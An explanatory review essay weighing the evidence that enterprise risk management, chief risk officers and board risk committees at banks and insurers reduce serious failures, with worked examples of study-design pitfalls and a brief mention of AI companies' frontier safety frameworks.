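# Do Formal Risk Management Frameworks Reduce Serious Failures? Evidence from Banks, Industry and AI Companies

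## What a risk management framework consists of and what would show that it works

A risk management framework consists of the written rules, roles and procedures an organisation uses to identify, limit and report its risks. Banks, insurers, oil companies and, more recently, developers of advanced AI have them. They are partly meant to prevent serious failures, which are rare events that threaten the organisation's survival or do great harm to others, such as a bank collapse or a refinery explosion. Whether they do so is a causal question, and the answer may differ between parts of a framework, since a company can appoint a risk officer without setting limits, or set limits that nobody enforces.

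### The working parts

Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of a company's risks in one programme instead of department by department. For example, if a bank's trading desk buys mortgage bonds while its lending desk makes mortgage loans, each desk may look safe on its own, but a fall in house prices would hurt both at once. Under ERM, someone adds the two positions together. This is usually the chief risk officer (CRO), the executive responsible for risk across the whole company. Many companies also have a board risk committee, a group of directors assigned to oversee risk.

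These people need risk measurement, which estimates how much the bank could lose on its positions. For serious failures, the relevant estimate is tail risk, the size of losses in the worst few per cent of outcomes. A risk limit is an amount of exposure that nobody may exceed without a named person's permission. If the limit on mortgage bonds is $500 million and the trading desk wants to hold $600 million, the desk has to ask that person. Granting permission is an override, which means a decision to go ahead despite a limit, threshold or objection. Some overrides are sensible, but a limit doesn't restrict exposure if managers override it whenever a desk reaches it.

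Besides limits on amounts, a framework can require approval for single decisions, so that a company cannot launch a product or restart a plant until a designated person or group has agreed. In hazardous industries the operator may also have to write a safety case, an argument that lists the hazards and the protections against them and gives evidence that the remaining danger is tolerable. Finally, there are outside checks by regulators, inspectors or external auditors, who do not report to the managers whose work they examine.

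### COSO, ISO 31000 and the three lines model

Companies that build a framework often start from one of two general guides. One comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five associations of accountants, finance executives and auditors. The current version, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), has twenty principles under five components: governance and culture; strategy and objective-setting; performance; review and revision; and information, communication and reporting. Under these principles, the board oversees risk, and the organisation decides how much risk it is willing to take (its "risk appetite"). The organisation then identifies its risks, ranks them by severity, responds to them and looks at them together as a portfolio. COSO says that enterprise risk management is neither a department nor a checklist. None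 of the twenty principles requires a numerical limit or gives a particular person the power to stop a decision.

COSO makes the modest promise that an organisation following its principles will have a "reasonable expectation" that it understands its risks and strives to manage them. It also lists fewer surprises and less variable performance among the benefits, but steadier results are not the same as fewer serious failures. A firm that underprices earthquake insurance can report steady profits for years and then take a large loss when an earthquake happens.

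The other guide is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. The guide has three parts. The principles describe the qualities of good risk management, such as fitting the organisation and using the best available information. The framework covers leadership, roles and resources. The process is a cycle: set the scope and the criteria for judging risks; identify, analyse and evaluate the risks; treat them; then monitor, record and report. Top management is accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies such as boards for overseeing it.

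ISO 31000 is guidance, and ISO does not allow its use for certification, so researchers cannot sort firms into those that comply and those that do not. ISO is revising the guidance and closed a ballot on a committee draft on 1 March 2026.

The "three lines" model, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), covers only who does what. In the 2020 version, the first line is the managers and staff who deliver the company's products and own the risks of doing so. The second line is risk specialists, including the CRO and compliance staff, who advise, monitor and challenge. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board, makes no management decisions, and does not vouch for activities it recently ran. External auditors and regulators stand outside all three. The IIA replaced this version with a new statement on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three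 Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new statement keeps the core structure.

Under the 2020 text, second-line staff may report straight to the board, and the law requires this in some regulated financial firms, but the IIA still describes them as "never fully independent from management". This matters for the evidence on CROs, because a CRO who objects to a trade is objecting to colleagues, who may have the authority to go ahead anyway. The IIA's British institute concedes in *Risk management and internal audit* that the model "cannot guarantee success", especially where the lines do not challenge each other effectively.

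AI companies have published their own rules, called frontier safety frameworks, for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. These frameworks typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards. Governments and companies endorsed the idea in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and related standards. It finds that the company frameworks are more concrete about what triggers action, but often omit how the company defines risk and why it set a threshold at a given level.

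### From a document to fewer failures

For any of these frameworks to prevent serious failures, the document must first change the organisation's decisions. Those decisions must then change its exposure, meaning how much it could lose or how much harm it could do, and the change in exposure must make serious failures rarer or smaller.

Each step in this chain can fail. Suppose the bank adopts a limit on mortgage lending. If loan officers approve the same loans as before and record them under another heading, the limit has not changed any decisions. Sociologists call this decoupling, which means that an organization has the documents and offices of a policy while its daily decisions go on as before. If the officers do refuse loans, but the trading desk uses the spare money to buy mortgage bonds, decisions have changed but the bank's exposure to mortgages has not. Even if the bank does reduce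 its mortgage risk, it may still fail because depositors withdraw their money for an unrelated reason.

Suppose that mortgage exposure above the limit accounts for 40 per cent of the bank's chance of failing, that managers respect the limit in half of the cases where it applies, and that half of the risk they turn away comes back through the trading desk. If the chance of failure falls in proportion to exposure, the limit removes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10, or 10 per cent of the chance of failing. With full compliance and no leakage, it would remove 40 per cent. If any of the three factors in this product were zero, the limit would have no effect.

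A study can test any one link in the chain from the framework document to decisions, exposure and failures. Interviews, committee minutes and records of refused proposals are evidence of whether the document changes decisions, and balance sheets are evidence of exposure. Only a comparison of failures tests the whole chain, but serious failures are rare enough that many researchers test an earlier link instead. ISO acknowledges that the effectiveness of risk management depends on its integration into governance, "including decision-making", and adds in a note that "Controls may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect."

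Researchers need some guesswork even to identify which firms have a framework. *Enterprise Risk Management*, a 2020 literature review, lists the usual methods. Some researchers treat the announcement of a new chief risk officer as a sign of enterprise risk management (ERM). Others search news databases for phrases such as "risk committee" or "integrated risk management", use the ratings that Standard & Poor's gave to banks and insurers, or send out surveys. An announcement or a phrase in the press shows that a document or an office exists, but is very little evidence of how the firm makes decisions. The review notes that past studies mostly reduced ERM to a yes-or-no variable or relied on surveys, and it calls for research on which components add value.

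### Why simple comparisons mislead

The obvious test is to compare firms that have a control with firms that do not. It can go wrong in either direction.

Cautious firms both adopt controls and take less risk, so firms with a control can fail less often even if the control does nothing. This problem is called selection. Suppose there are 1,000 insurers, half of them cautious and half bold. Over ten years, 2 per cent of the cautious firms and 10 per cent of the bold ones fail, whether or not they have a chief risk officer (CRO). Suppose also that 400 of the cautious firms have a CRO, but only 100 of the bold ones do. Among the 500 firms with a CRO there will be 8 + 10 = 18 failures, or 3.6 per cent. Among the 500 without one there will be 2 + 40 = 42, or 8.4 per cent. CROs would appear to cut failures by more than half.

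Other firms adopt controls because they are in trouble. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 banks are in difficulty and the other 900 are sound and never fail. A board risk committee lowers a troubled bank's chance of failure from 20 per cent to 15 per cent. Regulators press the troubled banks, and 80 of them set up a committee, as do 180 of the sound banks. The banks with committees then have 12 failures among 260, about 4.6 per cent, while those without have 4 among 740, about 0.5 per cent. Committees look harmful in this comparison because of reverse causation, in which the danger of failure leads banks to adopt the control.

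Both distortions can occur in the same industry at different times. According to a summary in *Enterprise Risk Management* of work on insurers by Mirna Jabbour and Magdy Abdel-Kader (2016), early adopters of ERM acted for internal reasons and recent adopters because regulators demanded it. A study that pools the two groups therefore mixes voluntary and compulsory adoption.

Case studies of disasters have a different problem, known as selection on failures, because they leave out the firms that had the same weaknesses and did not fail. Suppose 10 of 1,000 chemical plants explode and investigators find overdue maintenance at 9 of the 10. If 891 of the 990 other plants were also behind on maintenance, the share is 90 per cent in both groups, and overdue maintenance does not help to predict which plants explode. If only 99 of the 990 were behind, about one in twelve of the plants with overdue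 maintenance exploded, against one in 892 of the others. Reports on the 10 explosions would read the same in either case. An inquiry can still establish how one accident happened, often in detail that no statistical study offers, but it cannot show how common the weakness was elsewhere.

### Two study designs that do better

If a regulator assigned risk committees to banks at random, the banks with and without committees would include similar shares of cautious and troubled banks, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be fair. Regulators seldom do this, but they do impose rules on some firms and not others, and researchers can use that difference to study the rules' effects.

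Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that a rule affects with the change in a group that it does not. Suppose a regulator orders large banks, but not small ones, to set up a board risk committee. The invented figures below are the average loss in a bank's worst month of the year, as a percentage of its capital.

| Banks | Year before the rule | Year after the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
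| Large (under the rule) | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Small (outside the rule) | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −1 |

Losses fell by three points at the large banks. They also fell by two points at the small banks, which had no new rule, perhaps because markets were calmer. The estimate of the committees' effect is therefore the remaining one-point fall. Someone who looked only at the large banks would attribute all three points to the committees, while someone who compared the two groups only after the rule would find that banks with committees lose one point more than those without.

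The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the rule, losses at large banks would also have fallen by two points. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so researchers usually check whether losses in the two groups moved together in earlier years. The assumption is doubtful if, for example, the regulator acted because large banks had just had an unusually bad year, since their losses would probably have fallen by more than two points even without the rule.

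Regression discontinuity means comparing cases just above and just below the cut-off at which a rule starts to apply. Suppose the committee rule applies to banks with assets of $10 billion or more. A bank with $10.1 billion is very similar to a bank with $9.9 billion, except that the rule covers only the larger one.

| Assets ($ billion) | Under the rule? | Worst-month loss (% of capital) |
|---|---|---|
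| 8 to 9 | No | 6.0 |
| 9 to 10 | No | 6.2 |
| 10 to 11 | Yes | 5.4 |
| 11 to 12 | Yes | 5.6 |

Losses rise by 0.2 points for each extra $1 billion in size on both sides of the $10 billion cut-off. Extending the lower pair of figures up to the cut-off gives 6.3, and extending the upper pair down to it gives 5.3. The one-point drop is the estimated effect of the rule.

This design has weaknesses. Bankers who dislike the rule may keep their bank at $9.9 billion, and then the banks on either side of the line are no longer alike. Another rule may start at the same size, and then either rule could have caused the drop. The result also applies only to banks of around $10 billion, and a bank a hundred times larger may respond quite differently.

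Both designs measure the effect of coming under a rule, which differs slightly from the effect of having a working committee. Some banks already had a committee before the rule, and others will set one up only on paper. A finding of no effect can therefore mean that committees do not help, or that the rule produced committees nobody listened to. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence about decisions, such as minutes or records of loans the bank refused.

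## Company-wide risk programmes and firm performance

Most studies of enterprise risk management (ERM) test whether companies that adopt it are worth more, or have steadier results, than companies that do not. *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2011), which gives the best-known estimate, found that US insurers with ERM were worth roughly 20 per cent more than those without it, after allowing for other differences. Later researchers have looked at share-price volatility, efficiency and the cost of insuring a firm's debt, but very few have looked at failures.

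### The 20 per cent premium

Hoyt and Liebenberg measured value by Tobin's Q, which compares the market value of a firm's assets with the cost of replacing them. They approximated it as follows:

Tobin's Q = (market value of shares + book value of liabilities) ÷ book value of assets

An insurer with $10 billion of assets, $8 billion of liabilities and shares worth $3 billion has a Q of 1.1, which means investors value it at 10 per cent more than the assets on its books. Share prices reflect expected profits, so Q can include benefits that have not yet appeared in the accounts.

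An earlier version of the paper, Hoyt and Liebenberg (2008), describes the method in full. It covers 125 publicly traded insurers between 2000 and 2005, 24 of which showed signs of ERM. The average Q was 1.14 for insurers with ERM and 1.07 for the rest, a gap of about 6 per cent. But the two groups also differed greatly in size and ownership. Insurers with ERM had average assets of $93 billion, against $11 billion for the others, and institutional investors held an average of 79 per cent of their shares, against 43 per cent.

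To separate the effect of ERM from these differences, Hoyt and Liebenberg estimated two equations together:

1. A firm adopts ERM if a + b × size + c × institutional ownership + … + u is above zero.
2. log(Q) = α + β × ERM + other influences on value + v

β is the ERM premium, and u and v stand for everything the equations leave out, such as the quality of management. If well-run insurers are both more likely to adopt ERM and more valuable, u and v are positively correlated, and a simple comparison includes the effects of good management in the premium. Estimating the equations jointly allows for that correlation. The estimated premium was 16.7 per cent in the 2008 version and roughly 20 per cent in the published one.

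The adjustments almost triple the raw gap of 6 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the model. The method is most convincing when something affects adoption but has no separate effect on value. Institutional ownership is among the variables used only in the first equation, but large investors may prefer insurers with good prospects. In the 2008 data, Q correlated more strongly with institutional ownership (0.22) than with ERM (0.16).

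The size of the premium is also hard to believe. For the insurer in the example to have a 20 per cent higher Q (1.32) with the same assets and liabilities, its shares would have to be worth $5.2 billion instead of $3 billion, a rise of 73 per cent. Hoyt and Liebenberg mention that Guay and Kothari (2003) raised a similar doubt about earlier research on hedging, arguing that companies' derivatives positions were far too small to explain the premiums that some researchers attributed to them.

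If investors thought ERM raised a company's value by 20 per cent, share prices should jump when a company announces it. Beasley, Pagach and Warr (2008), in *Information Conveyed in Hiring Announcements of Senior Executives Overseeing Enterprise-Wide Risk Management Processes*, examined 120 announcements of a new chief risk officer (CRO) and found no significant reaction on average. Among non-financial companies, the reaction was more favourable for large firms and those with volatile earnings, and less favourable for those with a lot of debt or cash. Gupta, Prakash and Rangan (2012) found that investors were more likely to welcome a CRO at a company with weak corporate governance. Investors may have expected some of these hires, which would mute the reaction, but a gain of 20 per cent should still have some visible effect on share prices.

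Donald Pagach and Richard Warr studied changes at 106 US companies after they announced the hiring of a chief risk officer (CRO) between 1992 and 2004. Gatzert and Martin (2015) report in their review of the field, *Determinants and Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, that share-price volatility fell after the hire. Earnings volatility fell only at companies whose share price had risen on the announcement. Pagach and Warr found no other significant effects across a range of financial measures. With 106 companies, they could easily have missed a modest effect, but one as large as the insurers' premium would have been harder to miss.

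### Volatility, and the year 2008

*The Impact of Enterprise Risk Management on the Marginal Cost of Reducing Risk* (Eckles, Hoyt and Miller, 2011) gives a good theoretical reason why ERM might make a firm less risky. The following example illustrates its model with invented numbers. An insurer has two departments, each with $1 million to spend on protection. Department A has a 10 per cent chance of losing $10 million. Department B has an 8 per cent chance of losing $12.5 million and a 2 per cent chance of losing $50 million. At a fair price (the probability times the loss), each of the three risks costs $1 million to insure.

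If the departments decide separately, A insures its only risk and B insures the $50 million one, which leaves the firm with an 8 per cent chance of losing $12.5 million. A CRO who sees all three risks would spend the whole $2 million on B's two risks, leaving the firm with a 10 per cent chance of losing $10 million. The expected loss is $1 million in both cases, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely results vary, falls from about $3.4 million to $3 million.

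Eckles and colleagues predicted that firms able to reduce risk more cheaply would reduce more of it, though they recognised that a firm might instead use this advantage to take extra risk elsewhere. Of 354 publicly traded US insurers, 69 adopted ERM between 1995 and 2008. Adoption lowered the volatility of daily share returns by an estimated 13.9 per cent, after controlling for other influences. The estimated reduction grew from 12.3 per cent in the year of adoption to 17.5 per cent two years later. The comparison resembles difference-in-differences, but the firms chose whether and when to adopt.

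These estimates leave out 2008, when the median insurer's volatility was 71 per cent, against 32.5 per cent over the previous sixteen years. When Eckles and colleagues added 2008 but dropped the most volatile 1.5 or 3 per cent of all observations, the effect was smaller but still statistically significant. With every observation included, the estimated effect was still a reduction in volatility, but it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.308).

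Eckles and colleagues treat the extreme observations as noise, which is reasonable for estimating what ERM does in ordinary years. But 2008 matters most for studying serious failures, and they acknowledge that cutting the extremes probably removed firms close to bankruptcy.

*Enterprise Risk Management Program Quality* (Baxter, Bedard and colleagues, 2013) used Standard & Poor's ratings of ERM at banks and insurers to study the financial crisis. Firms with better ratings had better accounting results. Their shares did no better than those of other firms before or during the market collapse, but did better in the rebound. This could mean that good ERM helped firms to recover, but there is no sign that it protected shareholders from the fall.

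### Which parts seem to pay

Researchers can also use ratings to compare degrees of ERM. Standard & Poor's used five grades: weak, adequate, adequate with a positive trend, strong and excellent. McShane, Nair and Rustambekov (2011) compared the grades of 82 insurers with their Tobin's Q. Gatzert and Martin report that value rose across the first three grades but did not rise further for insurers rated strong or excellent. McShane and co-authors treated the lower three grades as traditional risk management and the top two as ERM. On that interpretation, competent management of separate risks is associated with higher value, but combining the risks in one programme adds nothing measurable.

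Farrell and Gallagher (2015), in *The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity*, found that firms with mature programmes had a Tobin's Q about 25 per cent higher. They measured maturity using scores on a five-point scale from the Risk and Insurance Management Society, a professional body. The involvement of top executives and the spread of a risk culture through the firm were the most important parts of the score. Both may be signs of good management in general, so the score may partly measure good management, which would raise value even without ERM.

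*The Value of Investing in Enterprise Risk Management* (Grace, Leverty and colleagues, 2010) provides the most detailed evidence on components of risk programmes. It uses surveys of insurers from 2004 and 2006 by Towers Perrin, a consultancy that employed one of the paper's four authors. The main outcomes are cost efficiency and revenue efficiency. Cost efficiency is the lowest possible cost of producing a firm's output divided by the firm's actual cost. Revenue efficiency is the firm's revenue as a share of what a fully efficient firm would earn from the same resources.

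Life insurers with even a simple economic capital model, which estimates how much capital the firm needs for its risks, were 8.4 per cent more cost-efficient. This was worth $63 million a year to the average life insurer in the survey. Insurers with a chief risk officer or a risk committee also had lower costs. Insurers whose risk managers reported to the chief executive or chief financial officer had higher revenue efficiency.

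However, having a CRO or a risk committee was associated with lower revenue efficiency. Grace and colleagues suggest that CROs may stop firms from selling high-risk products. If so, the lower efficiency is rare evidence in this literature that a risk office changes decisions. The survey does not record which products the insurers declined to sell, so this explanation is a guess.

### What counts as having ERM

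No rule required firms to disclose whether they had ERM, so each study relied on an indirect sign of it.

| Study | Sample | Evidence of ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2008 version | 125 US insurers, 2000–2005 | Keyword search |
| Pagach and Warr on the effects of hiring a CRO | 106 US companies, 1992–2004 | Announcement of a CRO |
| Eckles and colleagues | 354 US insurers, 1992–2008 | Keyword search |
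| Grace and colleagues | Insurers surveyed in 2004 and 2006 | Executives' survey answers |
| McShane, Nair and Rustambekov | 82 insurers, 2004–2008 | Standard & Poor's rating |
| Farrell and Gallagher | Firms in many sectors, 2006–2011 | Maturity score |

A keyword search for ERM may find little more than a job title. In the 2008 sample, Hoyt and Liebenberg identified 24 insurers with ERM, 15 of them because they had a CRO. They knew the appointment date for only eight of these CROs. Without dates they could not compare firms before and after adoption, so they counted an insurer as having ERM for all six years if they found evidence of it in any one year.

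Grace and colleagues list several ways that relying on CRO announcements can mislead. The CRO may not be using ERM, may be replacing an earlier CRO, or may be doing an old job under a new title. A firm can also appoint a CRO without announcing it. In defence of the measure, Gatzert and Martin cite a survey of 123 companies by Beasley and co-authors (2005), in which those with a CRO reported more advanced ERM. The title is therefore a fair guide, at least to what companies say about their programmes.

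If researchers misclassify firms at random, they will usually underestimate the effect, because each group contains firms that belong in the other. But the mistakes may not be random. Large companies receive more press coverage and write longer reports, so a keyword search is more likely to detect their ERM. The proxy would then partly measure company size.

### Which firms adopt ERM

Selection can bias the results in either direction, and research on adoption gives some idea which is more likely. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Characteristics of Firms Adopting Enterprise Risk Management*, Pagach and Warr (2007) started from 138 CRO announcements and used a hazard model, which estimates how a company's characteristics affect its chance of hiring a first CRO in a given year. A 10 per cent increase in debt relative to assets raised that chance by 7.8 per cent, while the same increase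 in earnings volatility raised it by 4.7 per cent and in share-price volatility by 14 per cent. Companies whose shares had recently done badly were also more likely to hire.

Poor performers may adopt enterprise risk management to fix a problem or, as Pagach and Warr suggest, to "window dress their management strategy". Pagach and Warr also found that companies were more likely to hire a chief risk officer when the chief executive's pay rewarded volatility. Their explanation is that boards appoint the officer to restrain a chief executive they have given incentives to take risks.

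The finding on debt is the least secure. Gatzert and Martin report that it was no longer significant in the version published in 2011, though volatility still predicted adoption. Liebenberg and Hoyt (2003), in *The Determinants of Enterprise Risk Management*, also found that indebted firms were more likely to appoint a CRO, but Hoyt and Liebenberg found the opposite in the later insurance samples.

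If troubled firms adopt ERM more often, simply comparing adopters with non-adopters makes it look worse than it is. Comparing firms before and after adoption can make it look better than it is. Suppose a firm whose volatility averages 30 per cent a year hires a CRO after a year at 45 per cent. Volatility will probably fall the next year whether or not the CRO does anything. Eckles and colleagues included past volatility in their model of adoption and found that it predicted adoption, but including it may not remove all of this effect.

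Among insurers, size and institutional ownership may bias estimates in favour of ERM. The adoption research therefore gives no general reason to adjust every estimate in the same direction. It shows that adopters already differed from other firms before they adopted ERM, often in ways that also affect the outcome.

### What the reviews conclude

Gatzert and Martin examined eight studies of firm value or performance and concluded that ERM generally has a positive effect. Their summary table marks four with an unqualified "yes" for a significant positive relation, but two of these are the 2008 and 2011 versions of Hoyt and Liebenberg's paper, which use overlapping data. The other four have a "yes" in brackets, including a study of 528 Malaysian firms that found no significant relation.

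Another of the four studies with unqualified positive results has a circular design. Gordon, Loeb and Tseng (2009) took 112 US companies and used the 53 with the highest share returns to work out what kind of ERM suits what kind of firm. They then tested whether companies closer to that pattern had higher returns. Because the pattern came from the best performers, some of the link between matching it and having higher returns was built in.

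Two more recent reviews are broader. *From Risk to Value* reviews 79 studies from 2000 to 2024. It concludes that evidence from developing economies, like most research in developed economies, supports a positive effect on value, but that findings still differ. In *Mapping the influence of enterprise risk management*, Zheng and colleagues analysed 135 documents, including 27 articles they considered high-quality. They conclude that ERM generally improves performance, especially where programmes are mature, though results are mixed in some settings.

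Counting positive findings is unreliable if journals are more willing to publish positive results than null ones. A meta-analysis could pool the estimates and check for this publication bias, for instance by testing whether small samples produce suspiciously large effects. Gatzert and Martin did not do so, and the abstracts of the two later reviews mention no such test, so the extent of publication bias in this field remains unknown. Pagach and Warr's mostly null results on 106 companies circulated in 2010 and appeared as a book chapter in 2015, while the value premiums of 20 and 25 per cent appeared in the *Journal of Risk and Insurance*. Publication bias would produce this pattern, but one case proves little.

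### From "worth more" to "fails less"

Even if the value premium were real, it would be weak evidence about serious failures. Suppose the insurer with a Q of 1.1 has a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that wipes out its shareholders. If investors discount its steady profits at 8 per cent a year, its shares are worth the annual profit divided by 0.08 + 0.01. Removing the chance of failure entirely would raise the value of the shares by 12.5 per cent, from $3 billion to $3.375 billion, but Q by only 3.4 per cent. Most of a 20 per cent premium would therefore have to come from something other than preventing such failures.

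A useful reduction in failures could also go undetected in these data. Halving the 1 per cent risk would raise Q by about 1.6 per cent, less than half the standard error of the 2008 estimate. Q also counts liabilities at book value, so it leaves out most of what policyholders and other creditors gain when an insurer becomes safer.

Firm value can rise for reasons unrelated to safety. Rating agencies reward ERM directly. When Standard & Poor's raised its rating of the reinsurer Munich Re in 2006, it cited the company's ERM as one reason. Gatzert and Martin suggest that firms with little debt may adopt ERM to take more financial risk later. The added risk could please shareholders while making failure more likely.

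Lundqvist and Vilhelmsson (2018), in *Enterprise Risk Management and Default Risk*, come closer to measuring failure. They scored 78 of the world's largest banks on ERM by searching their annual reports for related word combinations, then compared the scores with the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. With controls for finances and governance, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher had a swap price 0.21 percentage points lower, a difference of $21,000 a year on $10 million of debt. If creditors lose 60 per cent of their money in a default, that implies a yearly chance of default about 0.35 percentage points lower, ignoring the extra return that sellers of swaps demand for taking on the risk.

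That would be a valuable improvement, but it is based on the market's estimate of the danger, and markets badly misjudged banks before 2008. For very large banks, the price also depends on whether traders expect a government rescue. When Lundqvist and Vilhelmsson used credit ratings instead, they found no significant link with ERM after controlling for corporate governance.

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are another possible outcome, though a much milder one than insolvency. In *Enterprise Risk Management, Financial Reporting and Firm Operations*, Gao, Hsu and Liu (2025) use past restatements at non-financial US companies to predict ERM scores. Companies that had restated their accounts had lower scores, but this does not show whether ERM prevents restatements. The outcomes they examine include signs of earnings manipulation and the volatility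 of cash flow and share returns.

None of the studies described here uses actual insolvencies or large operational losses as its outcome. The 2020 literature review leaves ERM's effects on anything other than firm performance to future research. Some samples exclude failed companies. Grace and colleagues dropped insurers with zero or negative capital, and Gao and colleagues required continuous data from 2004 to 2014, which excluded any company that collapsed in 2008.

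The main obstacle is that failures are rare. The insurers with ERM in Hoyt and Liebenberg's 2008 data contribute 111 firm-years (a firm-year is one firm observed for one year). If the failure rate were 1 per cent a year, the expected number of failures among them would be about one, or about half that if ERM halved the risk. A researcher would need roughly 4,700 firm-years with ERM and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The entire sample of Eckles and colleagues, including 2008, has 2,680 firm-years.

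## Chief risk officers and board risk committees

Most of the evidence on chief risk officers and board risk committees comes from US banks. Many banks had both before the financial crisis of 2007–08, and a 2010 law made others adopt them. Because failures are rare, researchers usually look instead at how far a bank's shares fell on its worst days or over the crisis.

On these measures, banks with powerful risk officers and active committees did somewhat better than others, but banks that merely had a CRO or a committee did not. Requiring banks to have them did not measurably reduce risk. It is hard to tell whether a powerful risk function makes a bank safer or whether cautious banks give their risk officers more power.

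### The Risk Management Index

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Together these held 78 per cent of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, Ellul and Yerramilli collected six facts about each bank, mostly from its public filings:

- whether it had a CRO, or an equivalent officer responsible for risk across the whole company
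- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, excluding shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board committee responsible for risk had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks that year

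The pay items are a proxy for influence, assuming that a bank pays its important executives more. Ellul and Yerramilli left out shares and options because a CRO who holds a lot of them may have little reason to restrain risky trading.

Companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives. If the CRO was not one of them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the CRO earned slightly less than the fifth. If a bank had no CRO, they used the chief financial officer's pay or, failing that, the same estimate. These assumptions make weak risk functions look stronger than they are, which should make any link with lower risk harder to find. The results were stronger when they scored banks without a CRO as zero on pay.

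They combined the six items into a Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, which produces a weighted sum:

Index = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆z₆

Each z is one of the six items after subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts them all on the same scale. The weights (w) are those that make the index vary as much as possible between banks, given that their squares must add up to 1. Items that tend to occur together therefore get large weights.

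For example, suppose there were only three items: executive rank, high pay and having an experienced committee member. Rank and pay have a correlation of 0.6, and the third item is unrelated to either. The method would give rank and pay a weight of 0.71 each and the committee member a weight of zero, even if the committee member reduced risk more than rank and pay combined, because the calculation uses no information about risk. The advantage is that researchers cannot choose weights that produce the result they want.

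The average score rose from 0.48 in 1994 to 0.73 in 2009. Just before the crisis, when the average was about 0.67, JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18 and Citigroup 0.48. But Wachovia, which nearly collapsed in 2008 before Wells Fargo bought it, had an above-average score of 0.83.

The share of banks with a CRO rose from 40 per cent in 1994 to 97 per cent in 2007 and 100 per cent in 2008. Having a CRO therefore cannot explain why some of these banks did much worse than others in the crisis. The share was this high partly because Ellul and Yerramilli also counted chief credit, lending and compliance officers if they had a company-wide role. The standing of these officers varied much more. In 2006, the CRO was an executive officer at 57 per cent of the banks and among the five highest-paid executives at only 30 per cent.

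### How much lower was tail risk?

Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's tail risk as the average fall in its share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, which is 12 or 13 days. This fall averaged 4.7 per cent between 1995 and 2010.

Ellul and Yerramilli first compared each bank's average index score for 2005 and 2006 with its results in 2007 and 2008, controlling for features such as size, capital and existing bad loans. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6 per cent lower tail risk. Banks with higher scores also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. Higher scores were still associated with lower tail risk when they added ten investment banks and other financial firms, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers.

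Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk 5.4 to 13.2 per cent lower the following year. For the average bank, this would mean that its shares fell by 4.1 to 4.4 per cent on its worst days instead of 4.7 per cent. These differences are small compared with the losses that destroy a bank, and they do not measure how much the chance of failure changed.

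The raw correlation between the index and tail risk is close to zero (−0.03), so the result depends on the adjustments. Adjusting for size makes sense because large banks tend to have both higher index scores and higher tail risk, which would hide any benefit of a strong risk function. But the result is then only as reliable as the model of how size affects risk.

### Why the link may not be causal

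If powerful risk managers protected their banks in 2007–08, those banks should have held fewer of the assets that caused the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli's evidence for this is weak. Banks with higher scores on the index held smaller amounts of mortgage securities without the backing of a government-sponsored company, but this estimate assumed a straight-line relationship between holdings and the logarithm of a bank's size. The very largest banks held far more than such a line predicts. When Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for a curve, the estimated effect of the index shrank by 60 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant link between the index and derivatives trading.

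The lower rate of bad loans is some evidence that banks with strong risk functions lent more carefully. But the study does not show that these banks avoided the securities at the centre of the crisis, which would be the most useful thing to know.

Another problem is selection, since cautious banks may give their risk officers more power. Ellul and Yerramilli tested this using the financial crisis that followed Russia's default in 1998. If banks matched their controls to their risks, those that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened their controls the most. Instead, banks with above-median tail risk in 1998 had lower control scores from 1999 to 2009, and their scores rose no faster than those of other banks. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that this fits a fairly fixed "business model" or risk culture better than banks learning from their losses.

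Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in different years to remove the effect of a fixed culture, which produced the estimate of 13.2 per cent, the largest in the range. But a bank's score varies much less over time than scores vary between banks. When they modelled the scores, each bank's fixed characteristics, yearly trends and the other controls together explained 95 per cent of the variation. The comparison within banks therefore relies on the remaining 5 per cent.

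The estimated effect within banks is also fragile. Because the main index recalculates its weights every year, a bank's score can change even if the bank itself does not. Ellul and Yerramilli's *Internet Appendix for "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk"* (2012) repeats the analysis with one set of weights for the whole period, and the effect halves and is no longer significant. The same happens when they add a seventh item to the index, which records whether the managers' own risk committee reports to the board. The link found by comparing different banks holds after both changes. There is therefore fairly consistent evidence that banks with stronger risk functions have lower tail risk, but much less evidence that a bank becomes safer when it strengthens its risk function.

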